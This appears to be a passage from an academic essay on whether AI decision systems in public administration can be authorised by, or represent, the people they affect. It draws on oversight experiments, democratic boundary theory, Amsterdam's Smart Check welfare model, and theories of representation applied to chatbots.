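A second office might have a better model, which gets only 5 of its 1,000 outputs wrong. Its officer also overrides six outputs, and again four of the overrides are correct. Her override rate is the same 0.6 per cent, but she has caught 80 per cent of the errors, and only three of the final decisions are wrong.

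Telling the two offices apart requires checking the outputs that the officers approved. A colleague could take 200 approved files at random from each office and decide them again without seeing the model's recommendations. She would expect to find about 19 errors in the first office and almost none in the second. A target for overrides would not help, because an officer could meet it by rejecting files at random.

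An office that checked in this way would learn how good its oversight was, but not whether the officer had adopted each decision she approved. The first officer may have read all 96 of the bad files she approved and misjudged them, in which case the mistakes are hers. If she approved them without reading them, the decisions became the office's without her having judged them.

### Experiments on how officials use advice

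Some experiments suggest that people do not simply obey machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

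In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Reviewers who behave this way still use their own judgement, but they use it unequally across the people they assess. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

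Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a larger study with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not the system was biased, so their frequent disagreement did not work as a check on discrimination. According to a summary by EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions without eliminating it, which suggests that changing the advice did more to reduce bias than relying on people to correct it.

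*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a more worrying result by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which is when intervening could have helped most.

Officials may also give some outputs more attention than others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme risk scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. If that is typical, signatures within a single agency may reflect the caseworkers' own view of a family when its score is middling, but a view based partly on the score when it is extreme.

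How officials label a tool may also affect how closely they check it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines an algorithm register's assurance that caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a decision-support tool. It calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", partly because caseworkers may think Avola simply implements the law and so may not look for errors in it.

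### When officials use their own judgement

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines what can happen when caseworkers at the Swedish employment service do depart from an algorithm's recommendations. It uses data from 2022, when an algorithm predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work. The algorithm recommended a support programme for those with poor prospects and recommended that the others look for work on their own. A caseworker then decided. The booking system matched jobseekers with caseworkers more or less at random, so no caseworker could do better just by getting easier clients.

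Rambjer measured the share of people left to search on their own who found work. A high share is good because it means that the programme places went to people who would have struggled without them. She estimated that caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered this share by 1.3 percentage points and reduced employment overall, and that only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. These findings come from a working paper and depend on an estimate of what would have happened if everyone had followed the recommendations.

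Bad predictions seem to be only part of the explanation. When caseworkers kept people out of a programme because they expected them to find work soon, their predictions were better than chance. Rambjer thinks the caseworkers' own objectives matter too. For instance, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants disproportionately often, given their prospects of finding work, but caseworkers gave more of the places to people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants.

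These caseworkers met the conditions for adoption better than the Polish counsellors. They met the jobseeker, could add information and could reject a recommendation by recording a reason, so their decisions were to a considerable degree their own. But the government had told the service to prioritise reducing long-term unemployment, and the caseworkers served that aim less well than the algorithm would have. If their standing to decide for the public comes from elected politicians' instructions, using more of their own judgement may have made their decisions less faithful to the public.

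### When oversight works well

Human oversight can go well. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a randomised trial in child protection with a sample of 4,681. Some workers had an algorithm's help in deciding which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, and the others decided without it. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 per cent lower with the algorithm. This is good evidence that officials can do better with an algorithm than alone, though the trial does not show how many of the algorithm's mistakes the workers caught.

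Suppose oversight were even better than this, and an officer had plenty of time, understood every recommendation, caught all 100 errors in the invented office and left the 900 correct outputs alone. Every decision would then be fully hers, which is the most the argument from sign-off can show, but it would still be unclear whether she represents the people whose files she reviews.

Suppose a city investigator and a welfare rights adviser use the same program to look for mistakes in benefit payments. The investigator wants to find people who have received too much, while the adviser is checking one claimant's payments. Both read the whole file and reject the program's bad suggestions. The adviser acts for the claimant because he asked her to handle his case and can dismiss her. The investigator acts for the city, and checking more carefully does not change that.

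The investigator might answer that she acts for the public, which includes the claimant. This may be true if an unbroken chain of authority leads from the voters to her. But it gives him the same connection to her decision as any other voter, including those who want her to cut his benefits. Any closer connection would have to come from something else, such as a right to appeal or a say in the rules she applies.

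In child protection, the affected people may also want different things. A worker who opens an investigation may serve a child's interests against the parents' wishes. On Pitkin's substantive view, the fall in injuries is evidence that the workers in the trial acted for children. It is much weaker evidence that they were responsive to anyone, because a decision can make a child safer even if neither she nor anyone speaking for her influenced it.

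*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on oversight, which tends to focus on whether the judge or caseworker still exercises sound judgement. The paper argues that researchers must also ask whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. An investigator in Amsterdam who read an applicant's whole file and dismissed a mistaken flag would have spared her a home visit. The applicant would have benefited from the city's control over its model, but would still have had no say in what the investigator was looking for.

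## Whether the people who authorise are the people affected

An Amsterdam investigator reading a woman's welfare application works for a public that includes that woman and more than 900,000 other residents, most of whom will never apply for welfare. When residents approve a model, directly or through their politicians, most of them are approving something that will be used on other people.

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that a transaction is private as long as its consequences stay with the people who took part in it. If the consequences also reach others, and are serious enough to need regular control, those others form a public. Suppose a software company sells a hiring model to a supermarket chain. The public is then the job applicants whom the model sorts, wherever they live. They may not know about the model or about one another.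 Dewey worried that modern industry had so many remote effects that the people affected could no longer recognise themselves as a public.

His definition identifies who has an interest in controlling a system. Theorists have mainly used two tests to decide who is owed a say in it, and the tests give different results.

### Affected or subjected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, argues that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to AI systems. It argues from the premise that public decisions should include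 input from the people they affect, and concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate about a system's data, its objectives and the means of redress. This conclusion covers fewer people than the premise does, since many of the people a system affects may be citizens of other countries.

Robert Goodin concluded in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that a consistent version of the principle would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. Suppose Amsterdam wants to give a vote on its welfare model to the people whom the decision actually affects. If the voters reject the model, it never scores anyone, so whom the decision affects depends on the result, which depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, the city would have to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But that group depends on which options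 somebody chose to put to a vote. The city could have asked instead whether to raise benefits, or whether to open them to newcomers, and each question would bring in more people.

It seems strange for a world electorate to decide how one Dutch city checks welfare applications. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts an unlimited electorate as an ideal but argues for limits on what it may decide. One could also include only people whom a decision affects significantly, as Warren's wording suggests, but then somebody has to decide what counts as significant.

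The all-subjected principle instead gives a say to those who have to obey the rules. A law demands something of the people it binds, which gives them a special claim to help make it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) treats algorithmic systems as instruments of public power and argues that those subject to power must authorise its use. This test produces electorates much like existing ones, because most people who must obey a country's laws live there.

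The principle that everyone subject to a law should have a say in it leaves out people in other countries whom a decision harms. If a factory poisons a river that flows into the next country, the villagers downstream drink the water but get no say, because they do not have to obey the regulator that licensed the factory. Theorists also disagree about whether being subject to a law means facing coercion or just having a duty to obey. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, look for the most credible account of subjection and find that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating subjection as one of the ways a decision can affect people.

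Both tests include the Amsterdam applicant. They differ over her children, who go without if her payment is late but are not bound by the application rules. The second test is also unclear about her neighbours. All residents are subject to the city's rules as a whole, which supports an ordinary city election, but only applicants are subject to the scoring.

### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

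A vote cannot settle which of these tests to use, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Holding an earlier vote to decide that would raise the same question about its own electorate, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Democracies do vote to change who can vote. Swiss men refused women the federal vote in a referendum in 1959 and granted it in 1971. Both votes followed the rules of the time, but women's claim to vote was no weaker in 1959 than in 1971. The first result was wrong by a standard that did not come from the vote. Similarly, a city's voters could decide that only welfare applicants should vote on a welfare model, or that everybody should, and they could be mistaken either way.

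### An invented vote

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters holds a referendum on a model that would select benefit claims for investigation. Only 100 of the voters claim benefits, and the model would not affect the other 900.

| Voters | Approve | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 900 unaffected | 590 | 310 |
| 100 affected | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

With equal votes, the model passes by 600 to 400. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in a decision should instead be proportional to people's stakes in it. If each affected vote counts *w* times as much as an unaffected one, the totals are 590 + 10*w* in favour and 310 + 90*w* against. The two sides tie at *w* = 3.5, and the model fails at any higher weight.

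Strictly, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would exclude people with no stake, and the model would then lose by 90 to 10. Giving the 900 people a weight of one assumes that they have a small stake, perhaps as taxpayers.

Their proposal has a mathematical argument behind it. Measure how well each person's interests would fare under each of two options. Then apply a function that makes a given loss count for more when the person is worse off, and let each person's voting weight be the difference between her two results. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the winner will be the option with the higher total. Suppose, as a simplification, that interests were just monthly income and the function were the square root. Losing €100 would give someone with €900 a weight of about 1.72 and someone with €3,600 a weight of about 0.84, so the poorer person would have twice the vote. (Brighouse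 and Fleurbaey themselves measure interests by human flourishing and not by money.)

Equal votes offer no such guarantee. If the 90 opponents stood to lose ten times as much as before, the count would still be 600 to 400. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows formally that, without any information about stakes, the winning option can be worse than the best one by any amount, and that reweighting voters by their stakes can limit this gap.

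Brighouse and Fleurbaey also point out that how much a person has at stake depends on which options are being compared. If the town's caseworkers already investigate claimants harshly, a claimant may have little at stake in the choice between the caseworkers and the model, but a lot at stake in the choice between either of them and a system under which she is trusted. In a referendum on the first choice, she would count as barely affected.

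In the hypothetical referendum, the town validly authorised the AI system under rules that give each voter one vote, but the claimants did not authorise it, since nine in ten of them refused.

### The majoritarian's reply

A majoritarian can answer that equal votes treat people as equals and avoid a dispute over who has more at stake. Under weighted voting, whoever chooses between a weight of three and a weight of four decides the result in this town. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to derive stakes from a theory of justice, but people disagree about justice at least as much as they do about welfare checks. If the town voted on the weights, it would first have to decide how to weight that vote, so it would face the boundary problem again.

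Having more at stake can also be a poor reason for having more influence. Landlords have the most to lose from a rent cap, and people who make fraudulent claims have the most to lose from a good fraud detector. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that an interest in keeping fraudulently claimed money does not count as a stake under a sound theory of justice, but then the theory decides much of what voting was supposed to decide. They deny that measuring stakes would make voting pointless, because we can know that a choice matters a great deal to someone without knowing which option she prefers.

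The majoritarian can add that ordinary elections already allow for strength of interest, because people who care little often stay at home. In the invented town, if all the claimants voted but fewer than two in seven of the others did, and each group split as before, the model would lose. Constitutional rights also protect minorities, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard them as a rough application of their own principle.

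Some voting systems let intensity count without an official measuring it. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A claimant could use most of hers on the welfare model, but she might then have little left for decisions about her rent or her local clinic, and poor people often depend on several public services. *Voting Squared*, by the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, proposes selling votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. Four votes would cost 16 times as much as one, and welfare claimants are among the people least able to pay.

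These objections seem strong enough to reject weighted ballots as a practical reform for most elections. But they are reasons to think equal votes are a fair way for a town to decide, and a fair vote doesn't show that the claimants authorised the model.

The 900 can vote with the claimants' interests in mind, as a majoritarian might suggest, only if they know what claimants want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. In the first of its three studies, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, chose between a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a welfare application and an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Half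 of them gave their own view and half imagined being in the other group.

Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing to use the AI than non-claimants. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. A second study, with 1,462 people in Britain, found a gap of 5.7 points. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost correctly. There was no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made guesses more accurate.

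These gaps are consistent but too small to suggest that a real vote would be as lopsided as the invented one. They suggest that a well-meaning majority would still lean slightly towards a system that claimants like less than the majority thinks. In the American sample, the overall average would be almost 5 points higher than the claimants' own average because there were so many more non-claimants.

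### Smart Check from design to withdrawal

Amsterdam did not hold a referendum on Smart Check or ask its elected council to vote on it. The city began designing the model in 2019. It had visited every welfare applicant at home until 2007, and by the time of the project more than half of its investigations of applications still found nothing wrong. In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said the aim was to check only the people who needed checking.

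The city took more precautions than most. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how each factor contributes to a score. It left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. According to the Algorithm Register, staff got training and written instructions on how to avoid trusting the model too much.

Officials presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet recalls that members wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings did not persuade them. After six months the council stopped taking part and sent its March 2022 letter.

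The city first tested the model for bias in May. It ran the model on nearly a year of past applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city found that the model was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports calculated that, among applicants who had done nothing to deserve an investigation, the model flagged 43.88 per cent of those who were not Dutch, compared with 25.86 per cent of those who were.

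The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do. They erred in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. Among the cases that had not, they did the opposite. This almost removed the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and other applicants also grew. Lighthouse notes that when groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, reducing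 bias by one measure of fairness inevitably increases it by another.

City councillors learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed", not asked to vote. So the live pilot went ahead without a vote by the residents' elected representatives and against the wishes of the committee that spoke for welfare recipients.

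The register dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August. The model flagged more people than the city had intended. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. That would have been easy to fix, but the bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, and the city later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

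Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found a pilot with enormous bias very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had found biases in their work too. The register lists the model as out of use, and Bodaar said that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

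The Participation Council had asked for this result 20 months earlier, but its refusal was not the cause. The official who ended the pilot answered to elected politicians and gave the test results as his reason. If the model had passed the tests, the pilot might well have continued over the council's objection. De Koning doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He joined the team after the reweighting, when the council had already made up its mind. But if he is right, the city was consulting people whose consent it neither expected nor thought it needed.

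The council was also an imperfect stand-in for the affected public. Some of its members were advocates rather than recipients, and the model also scored first-time applicants. Recipients wanted other things more than either the model or the caseworkers. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demand for documents and its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Under Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle, the people affected would have had a say in which of these problems the city took up.

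### Approval in one place and use in another

Amsterdam built its model for its own residents, but a system can also be sold abroad. Within the EU, a company in Portugal will be able to assess its own hiring system, attach the CE mark and sell it in Finland. A Finnish job seeker has no part in that assessment. She does help to elect the European Parliament, which passed the AI Act, so a chain of delegation connects her to the rules. If an employer in Tunis buys the same system, the applicants it rejects have no such connection.

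*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common in the Global South, where algorithmic systems may govern people under arrangements designed by others and still accountable elsewhere. A government there may have formal authority over a system but depend on foreign infrastructure and have far fewer lawyers and engineers than the company.

Relying on a foreign approval does not solve this problem. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a legal system's legitimacy arises within a particular political community, so other communities can adopt its principles but not its institutional forms. A Tunisian regulator could copy a European test, but it would need to adopt the rules through institutions that Tunisians already recognise, explain the rules in terms they understand, and give them a real chance to challenge the results. The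 authorisation would then come from Tunisia, and the European certificate would be evidence about the system. That evidence might be weak, since Smart Check's biases reversed between two groups of applicants in the same city.

Sometimes a government uses a system directly on outsiders. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) mentions that the Netherlands has profiled visa applicants by nationality and ethnicity. The all-affected principle clearly gives an applicant in Rabat a claim to a say in this profiling. Whether the all-subjected principle does too is disputed. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that border controls coerce outsiders, so a state owes them a democratic justification too. David Miller replies that refusing someone entry to one country leaves her free to do other things, and so does not coerce her. Whoever is right, only Dutch citizens elect the parliament that oversees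 the visa service.

International rules might give outsiders some influence. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests asking whether the affected public has had a say in the principles behind such rules, through open consultation or representation. But governments usually represent people at international meetings, so representation there offers little to someone whose government ignores her.

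### People who cannot authorise anything

Three-year-olds, people with very severe cognitive disabilities and people not yet born cannot authorise an AI system, wherever they live, but it may still affect them. For example, when Smart Check wrongly flagged a parent, an investigation could delay money that a child needed for food.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their proposal rests on a more basic principle, that each person's interests should have effective representation in proportion to that person's stakes. Competent adults should normally represent themselves. For others, whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests should act as trustee and use their share of power. A parent is well placed to judge a child's immediate needs, but for long-term political questions Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the representation of children across all voters rather than give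 parents extra votes. They would do the same for future generations.

In Amsterdam, a parent would have been a good trustee, since she and her children both needed the benefit to arrive on time. A trustee is harder to choose in child protection. When an algorithm helps decide which families to investigate, the parent may be the person harming the child, and the agency has an interest in defending its own tool, so an independent advocate for children might do better than either. Future people are harder still to represent, because nobody can consult them. If a city replaces its experienced caseworkers with a model, people who apply in 20 years may find that nobody remembers how to do the work without it, and the voters who saved the money may have little reason to consider those applicants.

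A child's trustee may have authority from a court or a statute, but not from the child. If representing someone always required that person's authorisation, nobody could represent a three-year-old. Hobbes answered that a child can grow up and accept what her guardian did as reasonable, but by then the AI system will have affected much of her childhood. Michael Saward, a theorist of representative claims, uses the term "appropriate constituency" for the people whose judgement of such a claim should count. A small child can't yet make that judgement, so somebody else has to make it for her or it has to wait until she is older.

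## Representation without authorisation

Adults, like small children, often have representatives they never authorised. If a woman complains to the city council about traffic in her street, the councillors may take it as the whole street's complaint. Martin Luther King Jr. negotiated with the bus company and the city for the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, though no public election had given him the right to speak for them. If authorisation were necessary for representation, neither could have represented anybody. Several political theorists think such people do represent others, and explain how without relying on authorisation by the represented. If they are right, an AI system might represent people who never approved it, whether or not a regulator had approved it.

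### Recognition by an audience

In October 1971 the United Nations General Assembly voted to seat the government in Beijing as the representative of China, in place of the government in Taipei. China's representative changed because enough of the other member states had changed their minds about which government to accept. Neither government had just come to power, and the people of mainland China had not freely elected either one.

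The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues in *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006) that representation in general depends simply on a relevant audience accepting someone as a representative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The audience accepts her for a particular purpose, such as voting in an assembly or negotiating a treaty, and judges by its own rules of recognition. These rules set out who is eligible, who chooses among the eligible people, and how they choose. A parliament's rule might be to seat the adult citizen who wins the most votes in a district, while a king's might be to listen to whichever nobleman he has put in charge of a province.

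Rehfeld's account therefore allows for undemocratic representation. An ambassador from a dictatorship represents her country at the UN, even if most of its citizens want to be rid of the government that sent her. Critics can object to the rule that gave her the seat and still accept that she is a representative.

If this account extends to software, an AI system does not need official approval to be a representative. For example, if a planning committee began to accept an unlicensed chatbot's statements about what the city's tenants want, the chatbot would represent those tenants, at least before that committee.

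But approval could also become sufficient for representation. Suppose the committee decides to treat any system on a national register of consultation tools as speaking for tenants, and the agency that keeps the register checks only for security and accuracy. Once the agency registers a system, it represents the tenants before the committee, even if no tenant has ever used it. Registration has this effect because of the committee's rule. In the next town, where the committee listens only to elected tenants' associations, the same registration would not make the system anyone's representative.

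This would be only de facto representation. A tenant could object that the committee had no right to adopt such a rule, but she could not correctly deny that the system represented her before the committee.

### The claim made for SAM

Rehfeld's theory applies once an audience has accepted somebody as a representative. The political theorist Michael Saward is more interested in how people try to win that acceptance. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that representation consists of claims to represent others and the way people receive those claims. Even an election winner makes such a claim each time she speaks for her constituents, and some of them may reject it.

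Saward divides a representative claim into five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a portrayal of a referent, the real people or thing. The New Zealand chatbot SAM shows why it helps to separate these parts. Silvija Vuković, who writes about chatbots and populism, reports that Nick Gerritsen created SAM in 2017, called it the "politician of the future" and presented it as a neutral representative of all New Zealanders.

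| Part of the claim | An ordinary member of parliament | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The member | Nick Gerritsen |
| Subject | The member | The chatbot |
| Object | The constituency's interests, as she describes them | New Zealanders as a single public whom a neutral politician could serve |
| Referent | The people who live in the district | The nearly five million people who lived in New Zealand |
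| Audience | Her constituents | New Zealand voters, and the journalists who reported on SAM |

The member of parliament is both the maker of the claim and its subject. In SAM's case the two differ, so somebody can put a program forward as a representative even if it doesn't intend to represent anyone or understand what representing means. Saward gives a human example, in which he could claim to Western politicians that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of countries in debt. Similarly, when Diella's avatar told the Albanian parliament that it served the people, the government was presumably making the claim.

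The object, which is the maker's picture of the people represented, also differs from the referent, the people themselves. Saward compares a politician's picture of her constituents to a self-portrait by Rembrandt, which is not Rembrandt. A maker portrays people as having some characteristic and then presents the subject as having a matching ability. Vuković finds this pattern in arguments for chatbot politicians generally. Their supporters describe ordinary people as badly served by corrupt and emotional politicians, and offer an impartial machine as the remedy.

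People can always dispute how they are portrayed, a response Saward calls "reading back". Māori voters in New Zealand can choose to vote in separate electorates, which then had seven seats in parliament. One of these voters might have told Gerritsen that treating all New Zealanders as a single public took a side on whether Māori should have their own representatives.

*Making representations*, a commentary on Saward's work, argues that he could do without the referent, because he rarely uses it in his own examples and rival portrayals are enough to explain the disputes. That may be true of his theory, but in practice it is still worth asking which real people a portrayal leaves out, since some of them may be unable to offer a rival one.

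The five parts also show what was missing in the case of Smart Check. Amsterdam approved it as a tool for selecting files, and its register entry described it as one. If nobody presented the model to applicants as their representative, they had no claim of representation to accept or reject.

### Acceptance by the people concerned

An audience and a constituency may be different groups. Nadja Wilker points out that the audience in Saward's theory can be the group a claim is about, the whole electorate or political decision-makers. If a minister accepts SAM as the voice of New Zealanders but most New Zealanders do not, SAM has the acceptance of one audience but little claim to democratic representation.

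In *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (2016), Saward argues that a representative claim is democratically legitimate to the extent that the appropriate constituency goes on accepting it under suitable conditions. He does not require an election or independent proof that the representative is a good one, but people must accept the claim intentionally and voluntarily, without threats. It also matters whether rival claims can reach them, whether different kinds of people can make such claims, whether those who make them respond to criticism, and whether some groups are so marginal that nobody hears them.

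New Zealand met these conditions fairly well in 2017, because anyone could mock SAM or start a competing project. But Gerritsen lacked evidence that people accepted SAM. It never appeared on a ballot paper, and a person who messages a chatbot may only be curious.

A 2018 mayoral election in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, came closer to a test. Michihito Matsuda stood as the human proxy for a robot. According to Vuković, he said the robot would analyse citizens' opinions and requests and use them to make policies that benefited the majority. He finished third with about 4,000 votes, while the winner received more than 34,000. Saward regards low acceptance in open conditions as revealing, and by that standard the result suggests fairly clearly that Tama's voters did not accept the robot as their representative. If Matsuda had won, it would have been harder to tell whether voters had accepted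 the robot or Matsuda himself.

High acceptance is less informative in a country where people risk prison for criticising their representatives. For such places, Saward suggests favouring claimants who work to bring about the conditions for a free choice, as a second-best judgement. His examples include Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who campaigned for the rights of marginalised groups and was killed for it.

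Official approval can count against a representative. Saward cites the political scientist Sarah Maddison's view that a series of national elected bodies for Aboriginal Australians failed partly because the government had created and funded them, and partly because they had too little connection to Aboriginal communities and organisations. Similarly, if a government licensed an AI system to speak for a mistrustful minority, the licence might persuade officials to listen to the system but give the minority another reason to reject it.

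On Saward's account, the represented do not need to authorise anybody in advance, but their acceptance serves many of the same purposes as authorisation. Their acceptance resembles ratification, except that they can withdraw it at any time and it does not make the representative's acts legally theirs.

### Consulting a language model as the voice of a group

Wendy Salkin's theory gives the audience a larger role. If an audience treats someone as a representative, that is enough to make her one, even if the people she represents never find out. The woman who complains about the traffic becomes a representative in this way, though Salkin observes that she may have meant to speak only for herself.

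Four kinds of treatment can have this effect, which Salkin calls audience conferral. Suppose a city wants to replace its benefits counter with an online form, and an official prompts a language model to answer as a group of recipients over 60 would. In the model's output, the recipients would accept the form if they could also get help by telephone.

- Ascription: the official writes in the minutes that older recipients accept the online form.
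- Credibility conferral: he treats the model as a credible source on what they value or prefer.
- Testimonial reliance: he relies on its answer when working out what they want, and plans the telephone service accordingly.
- Invitation: he gives the model a place in the consultation to stand in for them.

He need not do all four, or think of the model as a representative. He might say he was only looking something up, and sometimes he would be right. An official who reads an opinion poll also relies on it to learn what people want, and it would be odd to say the poll speaks for them. Ascription and invitation are clearer signs than reliance, because they use the model's words where recipients would normally speak for themselves. Salkin also ties conferral to a particular audience and context, so the model could speak for recipients in this consultation without speaking for them elsewhere.

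Conferral is different from authorisation, even when they occur together. A tenants' association may authorise a spokeswoman, and the council may listen to her for that reason. But she becomes an informal representative because the council treats her as one, and she would still have become one if the council had wrongly believed that the association had sent her.

Salkin proposes a demanding test for whether the audience acts well, which is a separate question from how informal representation comes about. Before treating someone as speaking for a group, the audience must have concluded that she can reasonably be thought to know enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. If there is a presumption against treating her this way, the audience must also have good grounds for setting it aside.

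Whether the knowledge condition is met depends on the subject. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examined language models as delegates, who follow voters' wishes, and as trustees, who give weight to voters' long-term interests. Giving more weight to long-term interests brought the models closer to expert consensus on well-understood topics but made them more biased on controversial ones. This pattern was especially strong for the profiles of Republican and lower-income voters, and in larger models. Most welfare recipients have low incomes, so the official would have reason to be cautious, particularly about a contested matter such as home visits.

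Willingness is harder to apply. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) distinguishes people who take on the role voluntarily from those who do so over their own protests or without knowing it. A language model will usually answer in the voice of an older recipient on request, but that is weak evidence of the kind of willingness that would matter for a person. If the company that supplies the model agreed to this use, that would settle who is responsible for the model, but it would not substitute for the model's own consent.

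Salkin's condition about authorisation can be met if the group *would* authorise the representative. The official could find out by asking some older recipients whether they would let the model speak for them, but he could also ask them about the online form directly. Asking for authorisation would make more sense if recipients agreed to a standing arrangement covering many small questions, but few officials who consult a model in this way are likely to have sought one.

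Hypothetical consent is sometimes not enough. Salkin defends a strong presumption against outsiders speaking without deference for groups whose oppressors justified the oppression by calling them incapable of governing themselves. People with learning disabilities are a plausible example. An outsider can overcome the presumption only if the group has actually authorised her and she is in active conversation with its members. If a hospital used a model to speak for such patients, the model would meet neither condition.

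So someone can be an informal representative without the authorisation of the people she represents. But others are morally justified in listening to her only if those people have authorised her, or there is good reason to think they would. The official may therefore have given older recipients a representative and wronged them by doing so.

There are better cases for consulting a model. Salkin allows outsiders to represent a group when its members would face serious harm by identifying themselves, or when they ask for an outsider. Undocumented cleaners might prefer not to testify before a city council about unpaid wages. They could give anonymous accounts to an organisation they trust, and ask the council to put its questions to a model that draws on those accounts. The cleaners would know about the model and would have asked for it, and the organisation could check its answers with them.

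A model might also represent an argument rather than a group. This is the idea behind discursive representation, whose supporters want every important way of thinking about an issue to have a place in a debate, whoever is present. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* examines whether language models could help with this. A model that argued against online forms would not be reporting what older people believe. The chair would have to keep this clear, because an official could easily record the argument as older people's view.

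### Surrogates, gyroscopes and samples

Even elected politicians represent people who did not choose them. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge calls it surrogate representation when a legislator acts for people outside her own district. Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts, saw himself as representing gay people throughout the United States. A gay man in Texas could not vote for or against Frank, but might well have felt that Frank represented him in Congress more than his own district's member did.

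Surrogate representation shows that people can be represented by someone they did not authorise. However, Barney Frank could vote on laws only because voters in his Massachusetts district had elected him. A language model consulted about refugees or future generations has no vote to cast for them, so its influence depends entirely on who listens to it.

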